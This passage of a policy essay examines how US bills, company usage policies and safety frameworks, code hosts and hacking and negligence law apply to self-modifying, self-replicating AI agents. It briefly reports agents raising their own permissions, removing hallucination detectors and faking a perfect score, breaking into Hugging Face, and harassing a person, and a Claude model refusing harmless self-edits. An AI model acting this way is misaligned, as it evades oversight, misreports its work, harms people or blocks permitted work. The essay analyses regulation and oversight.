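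Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans.

### Monitoring and shutdown

Two bills with sponsors from both parties are much narrower. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, sponsor the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would set conditions on the agreements under which AI companies let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test their models before release, but it would not ban anything. NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer of a "frontier"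 system promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build it, including an estimate of the work AI did without human review. The tests would also have to measure how well the system can do AI research by itself.

In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides argues that the government can't currently track how fast AI is taking over this work inside the companies. The bill would help only with companies that agree to testing. A company that didn't want to disclose anything could decline to sign, and the new condition would give it another reason to decline.

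NIST would also have to assess trends in AI's ability to do AI research, using the companies' disclosures and "other information". The other information could include published results from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and its successors, so officials might study these projects even though the bill places no duties on them.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

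The bill uses a broad definition of an AI system, which includes any software that operates autonomously by using AI. Ouroboros and Automaton fit it easily. The duties, however, apply only to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices
- the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar
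- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year

The bill exempts people who use a system or offer it to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. At $2 an hour for an H100 GPU running at full speed, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the US states' threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum would buy more operations, so the bill would cover fewer models. The Secretary could correct for this in the required annual update of the definitions.

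The bill's list of incidents is more relevant to self-modifying agents than its list of companies. It includes cases where a system changes its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation, even if nobody is injured. Until joi-lab closed a loophole in April, an Ouroboros agent could raise its own permission level, which resembles changing its safety restrictions. But an owner who turns on evolution mode has arguably authorised many such changes in advance.

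In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to incidents such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, endorsed the bill but not the Sanders and Casar ban, and called for a more measured approach.

By early December, none of the bills seems to have moved past introduction. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the Whitesides and Harrigan bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced. The official record of the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, likewise shows the version introduced in July. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

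### "Model", "system" or "frontier developer"

The table shows how each proposal would apply to three projects and to a downloaded model that edits or retrains its own weights, like the one in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The conclusions about Khanna's plan and the Sanders and Casar bill are less certain than the others because they are based on published descriptions of the wording.

| Proposal | DGM | Ouroboros | Automaton | Self-retraining model |
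|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Covered: nobody approves each edit | Covered in free evolution: models review the edits | Covered: edits and copies itself | Covered if nobody approves the new weights |
| Khanna's ban | Probably not: the weights stay fixed | Probably not: it edits its rules, but not the model | Probably not: its edits and copies leave the model unchanged | Possibly: the model changes, but the gains may not be recursive |
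| Sanders and Casar's precursor ban | Probably: rewrites its own tools | Probably: rewrites its core code | Probably: rewrites its code and tools | Probably: new weights change what it does |
| Whitesides and Harrigan's monitoring | No: research team has no federal testing agreement | No: owner has no testing agreement | No: owner has no testing agreement | No: modifier has no testing agreement |
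| Lieu and Moran's kill switch | No: academic use | No: owner earns far too little | No: no verified profit, let alone $500 million in revenue | No: owner sells no large hosted service |

Changing one word would reverse several of these verdicts. If Khanna's ban applied to "systems" that change their own containment or shutdown controls, it could cover Ouroboros in "pro" mode, where the agent can edit its safety files. It could also cover the DGM agent that removed the markers that detected its hallucinations, if a court counted a detector as a control. If the Sanders and Casar ban applied to a "frontier developer" instead of any "person", all four of its verdicts would probably become "no".

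Whether a rule covers models, systems or frontier developers also determines who must comply. A rule about models applies mainly to the company that trained the model, while a rule about systems can apply to whoever assembled or ran the agent. A rule for frontier developers, the approach most US laws already take, leaves out small groups whatever their agents do.

Self-replication gets less attention than self-improvement. An *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Sherman of California offered in June, explicitly mentions self-replication but only expresses the view that the government should work with frontier companies on research to control it. The Kill Switch Act has a more concrete clause about a system gaining access to its own weights, but that clause wouldn't apply to a harness-only copy, which needs no weights, or to a model whose owner gave it the weights.

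### The problem of defining self-improvement

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry and is generally wary of new regulation, argues that a ban on recursive self-improvement needs a definition first. The definition would have to settle whether it counts when engineers use a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, and whether it counts when the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica doubts that a ban would mean much without clear answers. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to his bill with Sanders, but the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

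A broad definition of self-improvement covers too much ordinary software. For example, a phone changes its own functions when it installs an update. Restricting the rule to AI would exclude the phone, but perhaps not a spam filter that retrains every night on messages users report. The restricted rule would also cover Hermes Agent, which writes itself instructions after solving a hard problem. Most people wouldn't want a federal agency to approve each of these programs.

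A narrow definition of self-improvement is easy to avoid, sometimes by accident. In SIA, one model retrains another, so the combination gets better although neither model improves itself. An owner could also run two agents that edit only each other, so that both have new code after every round without either having modified itself.

Adding the word "recursive" narrows the definition further, because a prosecutor would have to show that the agent had become better at producing improvements. Researchers needed a controlled experiment to show this for hyperagents, and an ordinary owner has no comparable evidence. A rule that required such proof would be almost impossible to apply to a private copy of yoyo.

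Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical that an intelligence explosion is close, offers a better answer to Lorica than Casar did. Narayanan argues that people don't have to check every task as long as they can still oversee the whole process at enough points. The danger, in his view, is a closed loop in which AI builds its successor and no such points remain. He considers such loops a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds.

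This would settle Lorica's examples fairly well. A coding agent that improves a training pipeline wouldn't count if people decide what to train and whether to use the result. An agent that picks the best experiment would count only if its choice went straight into the next version of the AI. Someone would still have to decide how much oversight is enough, since the process is still effectively automatic if a person approves everything.

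The independent projects automate the self-improvement loop far more completely than the large companies do. In the DGM, for example, software ran the whole search. A law that banned only fully automated loops would prohibit a fairly harmless experiment but permit a much more powerful one with a few human checkpoints. The law would therefore also need a condition on how powerful the loop is, such as the amount of computing it uses or the abilities of the models it produces.

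On 7 December, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can use for recursive self-improvement, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package introduced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

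A cap is more flexible than a ban, but the state still has to define what counts towards it. If a lab uses a GPU cluster to test a new coding agent and the agent later helps to train the next model, the state has to decide whether those tests count. The Whitesides and Harrigan bill avoids the question for now and calls for measurements from companies. Its estimate of work done without human review could eventually give legislators a basis for a definition.

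For small projects, defining dangerous permissions may be more useful than defining self-improvement. A rule could require a person's approval before an agent removes its own spending limit, disables its logs or starts a copy on another machine. The rule would apply whether the agent edits itself, a partner or a settings file, and Hermes could still write its instructions. The owner would have to ensure that the agent couldn't approve its own requests.

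### Enforcing a ban on code that people have already copied

Any ban on the independent projects would come after the code had spread. The repositories are small enough to download in seconds, and copies on private computers would remain after the originals were taken down. A court could order a developer to remove a repository, but it couldn't verify that thousands of unknown people had deleted their copies.

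Many of the developers are also outside the United States. Researchers in Canada and Japan developed the DGM, and the creator of Ouroboros is affiliated with an institute in Moscow. A US ban would apply mainly to Americans who run these agents. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the new department seek international agreements, and Khanna's plan calls for enforceable agreements and export controls. Even a treaty that restrained large laboratories might be hard to apply to an agent that is just a Python file.

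Running agents are also hard to detect. A company that hosts a model may notice unusual requests, so pressuring the companies that supply models and servers is more promising than searching for the code. However, an agent that uses a downloaded model on a home computer sends no requests to a model host. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit, since a company can shut down the models it hosts but not copies that others run from weights it has already published. A ban on possession, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, could in principle cover home computers, but prosecutors would usually learn about an agent only after it had harmed someone.

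The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes a ban on publishing code harder to defend than a ban on running it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted posting encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The program remained easy to find online despite the order.

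Under the approach in *Corley*, the government would have to show that a ban on publishing a self-modifying agent served a substantial interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The government would have difficulty showing this for yoyo. Yoyo's developer could point out that the known harms are small, that the repository is also a public record of an experiment, and that the government could regulate unsupervised use instead. The government would have a stronger case against a complete worm like the one Guan and colleagues built and withheld, because such a program could do serious damage as soon as someone ran it.

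Free-speech protection is less settled for model weights and for code written by an agent. Nobody can read 27 billion weights the way a person can read a Python file, so a court might treat weights more as a machine than as an explanation of one. An agent wrote most of Hope's commits. It has no free-speech rights of its own, but a person who chooses to publish its code could still claim protection, as a publisher can for text that somebody else wrote.

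A ban on publication could also make the remaining projects harder to study. Outsiders know about yoyo's nonworking audit switch and the DGM's faked perfect score because the developers published their records. Law-abiding developers would probably stop publishing first, while owners of private copies could continue unnoticed. A ban on specific conduct, such as letting an agent copy itself to a machine without the owner's permission, would leave those records public and give prosecutors a specific act they could prove.

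## Reach through model companies, hosts and general law

An agent that no AI law mentions still needs a model, a place to keep its code, a computer and some money. Companies usually supply most of these, and they can enforce their own terms without going to court. The person who starts the agent is also subject to general laws on hacking, negligence and defective products, many of which predate language models.

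### What the model companies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban harmful uses of their models, but none of their usage policies has a rule on self-replication or self-improvement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans malware and automated tools for breaking into many systems without permission. It also makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools and browsers. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives 20 examples of banned behaviour, such as installing back doors, but none involves an agent that edits or copies itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans breaking into other people's systems, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans malware and disrupting other people's services.

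The companies' rules on training other models are stricter. Google's rules are in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which also forbid customers to extract or replicate the company's model weights.

| What an agent does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits its own harness | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Starts a harness-only copy on a rented server | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
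| Breaks into a machine to copy itself | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Uses the company's model to train another model | Needs permission to train on outputs | Banned if the new model is meant as a substitute for OpenAI's | Banned if the new model competes with Google's |

Read broadly, Anthropic's terms would require its permission for SIA's weight training, because a feedback agent running on Claude decides how to retrain the other model. Automaton could break several rules even without modifying itself. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, which might include the Polymarket bets that Sigil Wen suggested as a source of income. Anthropic bans automated account creation, so a child agent wouldn't be allowed to register for its own Claude account. OpenAI now also requires its approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Conway appears to be such a service, so OpenAI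 could cut off GPT for every Automaton on Conway's cloud by refusing approval.

yoyo may conflict with a term that has nothing to do with self-modification. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product. yoyo normally runs on Claude, and its one fixed goal is to rival Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude to many companies that make coding tools, so it presumably interprets the clause narrowly, but the clause could still give it grounds to close the account.

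These policies would also have covered MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban harassment, and under Anthropic's rule on agents, an operator can't excuse it by saying that the agent wrote the post. The companies can suspend users who break the rules, but only if they notice the violation. A yoyo session looks much like any other programming session to a model company, because a request to edit a file may not reveal that the file belongs to the agent.

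A supplier can also accidentally stop an agent from modifying itself. In *Claude Refused to Let My Self-Evolving AI Edit Its Own Files*, Nitu describes an agent that ran on Claude through Anthropic's software kit for building agents and had made more than 200 accepted rounds of changes to its own code. When the agent opened a harmless file it had written, a reminder appeared with an instruction to refuse to improve the code, and the model complied. The same thing happened with more than 15 files, including the agent's whole notification system.

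Nitu found the reminder's wording in the installed version of the kit. But the trouble began three generations after Nitu switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so the new model may have followed a reminder that the old one ignored. Claude also wrote the post, so some of the details may be wrong. Either way, something Anthropic supplied stopped the agent from editing important parts of itself, and Anthropic could have done so without knowing the project existed.

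### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Model companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities in their own models that would require stronger safeguards. These thresholds do not apply to what outsiders build with the models, but any added safeguards would also affect outside agents that call those models.

Anthropic has dropped self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Its first policy, from September 2023, required them if a model reached a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't justify the stricter standard. Version 3.4, which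 Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on 2 December, has no replication threshold.

The policy does have a threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

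Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years' progress in one would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

METR's November estimate, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, comes close to the speed condition. But these scores are only one measure of progress, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and legislators have the same problem defining recursive self-improvement.

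OpenAI's position on replication is similar. Its *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. Replication is instead a "research category", which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as a group of emerging risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or test well enough. The 2023 version had a broader category called model autonomy, so OpenAI seems to have demoted replication, though less explicitly than Anthropic did.

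A commentary on the update, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI doesn't consider replication worrying enough unless someone can identify a specific harm it would cause. It argues that people may not be able to predict how a replicating system will cause harm. I find this fairly persuasive, because the copies may be hard to remove by the time the harm is specific enough to describe.

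OpenAI may since have changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has addressed the related danger that misaligned models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025).

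A replication threshold at these companies wouldn't have covered the models that have copied themselves in experiments, because those models came from other developers. It also wouldn't cover other developers' small models, which Zhou and Freeman warned about. Anthropic could therefore drop its threshold and still publish their warning without contradicting itself.

### Code hosts, clouds and payment services

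GitHub hosts the code of most of these projects, and its rules deliberately allow some dangerous software. GitHub bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, such as by delivering malware or controlling hacked machines. It allows "dual-use" code, which can help both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people who post it mean well.

GitHub may restrict access to dual-use code if an attacker is using it in a very widespread campaign. It usually does this by requiring people to log in, and removes the code only as a last resort. It tries to keep restrictions temporary, allows appeals, and doesn't aim to remove every copy.

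These rules grew out of a dispute over security research that didn't involve an AI agent. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using. Security researchers criticised the removal, as The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021) reports. GitHub then consulted them and published clearer rules that June, which it explained in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

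GitHub's current rules clearly allow yoyo and Automaton. They might even allow a worm like the one Guan and colleagues withheld, as research, until someone used it in an attack. GitHub has more power over yoyo than over most projects because yoyo's sessions also run on GitHub's computers. GitHub also bans excessive automated bulk activity, so it could act against an agent that flooded other projects with proposals, whether or not the agent modified itself.

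A cloud company can suspend a rented server after a complaint that it is attacking other machines, without finding out whether an AI is responsible. The company often has the customer's name and payment details, which could help a victim identify the owner through a court order. Automaton's standard set-up puts Conway between the agent and the data centre, so a victim might have to go through two companies.

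Payment services can also cut off an agent's money. A bank can close the owner's account, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins at a particular address. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, did this in 2022 after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. But the issuer has to know which address to freeze, and an owner can give the agent a new wallet.

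### Hacking laws and the careless owner

The closest precedent for a runaway self-replicating program is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988. It copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had expected and made many computers unusable. Morris argued that he hadn't intended the damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

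Congress has since rewritten that part of the law, but someone who tells an agent to spread to strangers' machines would still be in serious legal trouble. Arguing that the agent chose which machines to attack would be a weak defence, since Morris didn't choose each of his targets either.

A careless owner is harder to prosecute. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn money honestly, and the agent breaks into a company's server to get customer data. The main US hacking offences require the defendant to act intentionally or knowingly, and this owner never meant to access the server. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers some reckless damage, but the defendant must still know the act is unauthorised. If the owner learns of the break-in and leaves the agent running with the same permissions, a prosecutor would have a stronger case if the agent did it again.

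### Negligence and faulty products

The victim could sue the owner even if there is no crime. In a negligence case, the victim generally has to show that the owner had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. US courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

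B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of a loss that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose approving an agent's messages to strangers takes its owner ten minutes a week. At $30 an hour, that costs $260 a year. If approval would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500, so skipping approval is negligent. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 and skipping it is reasonable.

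Nobody knows the probabilities, and courts use the formula to guide their reasoning rather than to calculate an answer. But each published incident makes it harder for an owner to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. After the attack on Shambaugh, for example, an owner who lets an agent publish posts about strangers without review can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a problem.

Owners also can't easily blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable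 or had another cause.

In negligence cases, courts often refuse compensation for financial losses, such as a day's lost sales, when there is no injury or property damage. Damage to reputation usually falls under defamation law instead, which would require Shambaugh to show that the post contained false statements of fact and that the operator was at least careless in letting the agent publish them.

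Product liability mainly applies to commercial suppliers, who may have to pay for harm from a defect even if they were careful. US courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after release, which is directly relevant to self-modifying agents.

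The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so yoyo's developer would probably be exempt. Someone who sold access to a modified Ouroboros could count as its manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not harm to reputation.

Several of these projects use the MIT licence, which says that developers aren't liable for damage. This may protect a developer from claims by someone who downloads the code, but not from claims by a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger never accepted the licence.

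### An agent on its owner's computer

Most of these controls don't apply when an agent runs a downloaded model on its owner's machine, and if the agent doesn't buy anything, there are no payments to block either. The model's licence may set conditions, but the developer can't see whether the owner follows them. An internet provider could disconnect the owner, but would first need a reason to suspect something was wrong.

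That leaves the owner's liability, which is a weak deterrent if victims can't find the owner. In the negligence example, approving messages cost $260 a year and prevented an expected loss of $500. If only one victim in ten could identify the owner and win in court, the owner's expected bill without approval would be $50, so a selfish owner would skip the approval step. An owner with few assets has even less to lose, since a court can't collect $50,000 from someone who has $2,000.

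A court can order an owner it has identified to switch the agent off. If the agent has already copied its model and harness to other people's machines, that order won't stop the copies.
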